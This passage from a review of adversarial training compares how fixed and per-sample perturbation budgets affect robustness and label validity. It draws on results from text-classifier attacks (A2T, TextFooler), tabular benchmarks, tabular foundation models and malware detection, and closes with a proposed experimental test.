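A per-sample budget set by a half-distance sphere roughly limits aggressiveness to 0.5. FENCE averaged 0.49 on Neris and 0.54 on Virut, so many of its examples would fall outside such a sphere. AIMED's average was more than 80 times this limit, although its files still ran and the attack is designed to preserve their malicious behaviour. The paper's table gives AIMED a standard deviation of 0 and MoEvA2 one of 629, but these two entries have probably been swapped, so a few extreme files may dominate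 AIMED's average. A radius small enough to prevent wrong labels can therefore exclude most of the changes that a real attacker would make.

### Three effects in one text experiment

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, measured all three effects. Like TextFooler, their attack, A2T, replaces words with neighbours from counter-fitted word vectors, but it uses the gradient to decide which words to replace first and a smaller model to check similarity. On 1,000 film reviews it took about a third of TextFooler's time, which makes it practical to generate new examples before every training epoch.

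They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related language model, on the original texts and the altered ones. These are the results for BERT, with ordinary training before the arrow and A2T training after it:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success of A2T | Success of TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.0% → 94.5% | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% |
| Film-review sentences | 85.4% → 85.6% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
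| Yelp reviews | 96.3% → 96.7% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 90.3% → 90.2% | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, and the model became much harder to fool with A2T. Protection against TextFooler was substantial only on IMDB, even though both attacks use the same kind of word vectors. A2T used strict similarity limits in both training and testing, while TextFooler used its original, looser limits. No human readers checked either attack's texts, so the last column doesn't measure resistance to attacks known to be valid.

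Yoo and Qi also tried a version in which a language model suggests the replacements, which fit the sentence but may change its meaning. Across BERT and RoBERTa on the four datasets, training with synonyms raised clean accuracy in six of eight cases, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Training with the language model's suggestions lowered it in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The largest losses were on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A single word can easily change that answer, so we would expect the largest losses there if wrong labels cause the damage.

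Morris and colleagues' loose training set was much larger than their strict one, but Yoo and Qi aimed to generate the same number of examples with both methods, equal to 20% of the training set in each epoch. The synonym attack may have generated fewer, because the program stops once it has tried every training text, and after training the attack succeeded on fewer than 16% of test texts. The number of examples could therefore still explain part of the difference.

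Wrong labels may also have distorted the robustness scores. RoBERTa resisted synonym attacks better than BERT, but attacks that used the language model's suggestions succeeded more often against RoBERTa than against BERT. Yoo and Qi suspect that when a suggestion changed the meaning, RoBERTa, the better model, more often gave the correct new answer, which the test counted as an error.

### Rule-obeying attacks on tables

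Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, tested more than 200 neural networks on tables from finance, medicine and computer security. Their test attack, CAA, first uses gradients and then a genetic search, and any altered record that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack. These are the results for five network designs on phishing data, before and after adversarial training:

| Network | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, both classes |
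|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 94.0% → 93.1% |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 94.5% → 93.3% |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 92.8% → 92.5% |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 92.0% → 86.2% |
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 94.6% → 70.0% |

Robust accuracy here covers only phishing pages, the class that an attacker would disguise. TabNet had the highest robust accuracy of the networks, largely because it labelled most pages as phishing. The clean results imply that it flagged about 59% of legitimate pages. Its AUC fell only from 98.6% to 94.7%, so AUC is a poor measure of false alarms. On loan data, TabNet made the opposite error and predicted that practically every borrower would repay, which gave it 79.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

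The gains for TabTransformer, RLN and VIME are more convincing because the models' clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point or less. These gains show that adversarial training can protect against attacks that use valid examples. The benchmark does not compare valid with invalid training examples, so we can't determine from it whether the training examples also had to be valid.

Simonetto and colleagues found that, for networks with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the validity rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them. After adversarial training with added synthetic data, the two were related for only three of the five network designs. A good score against invalid examples is therefore weak evidence of protection against valid ones.

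Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied models that have learned from large numbers of artificial tables. Such a model classifies a new record by comparing it with a set of labelled records, called its context, so its users don't need to retrain it. Djilani and colleagues replaced records in the context with altered versions that kept their labels. They used either CAA or only its gradient stage, CAPGD, which also obeys the rules. On the phishing data, one model, TabPFNv2, had the following robust accuracy:

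| Context | Under CAPGD | Under CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| Records altered by CAPGD | 94.7% | 25.9% |
| Records altered by CAA | 96.1% | 69.4% |

The model became almost immune to CAPGD without gaining any real protection against CAA, although both attacks produce valid records. CAA's genetic search evidently finds changes that CAPGD misses. The result was less extreme elsewhere. Across two models and three datasets, training on CAPGD examples raised robust accuracy under CAA by 0.7 to 19.8 percentage points. Training on records altered by CAA lowered overall clean accuracy by at most 2.1 points. As with MoEvA2 on malware, training on valid examples did not necessarily protect against a different attack.

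A robust Android malware detector doesn't have to raise many false alarms. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winner of a detection contest that limited false alarms to 1% of harmless apps. One contest attack changed yes-or-no features of an app and could produce combinations that no app has. Another modified real apps while preserving what they do. The winning detector outperformed the next-best entry by up to 266% under the feature attack and up to 217% under the attack on real apps. It also detected more unaltered malware than any other entry.

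These margins don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. DeepTrust passes each app through a series of networks until one meets a set condition for making the decision, and only some of the networks are trained on adversarial examples. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues credit DeepTrust's robustness mainly to the differences between the networks, which make the system's response harder for an attacker to predict.

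### Isolating the value of per-sample budgets

The test proposed for adaptive neighbourhoods used artificial data so that the true labels would be known. On real data, an experimenter could isolate the value of per-sample budgets by training two copies of a model with the same attack, distance measure and average budget. One copy would use a fixed radius for every input, and the other would use a separate radius for each. The experimenter would then test both only on examples judged valid.

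The experimenter should also report clean accuracy for each class, to expose a model like TabNet that gains robustness by favouring one class. The test should attack each model with new examples rather than reuse those that fooled an earlier model. On IMDB, Yoo and Qi's A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 94.0% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled ordinary BERT, but a new TextFooler attack still succeeded 66.0% of the time. If the attack produces an invalid example, it should keep searching, since a valid one may exist. The attack should use the same limits for both models, because limits based on the per-sample radii could favour the model trained with them.

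None of the studies of tables, text or network traffic described above has made this comparison. Morgan compared fixed and adaptive radii on iris data, but did not match the average budget or check the species of the altered flowers. (The solar recordings in his other experiment were images.) Erdemir and colleagues matched the average change, but varied the budget between columns rather than between records. The training studies in this section did not compare fixed with per-sample radii.

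The malware result suggests that the test should also include a realistic attack with no distance limit. Per-sample radii could reduce wrong labels in training and improve robustness within the spheres, yet leave the model as vulnerable as before to a program like AIMED, which produces working files far outside those spheres.
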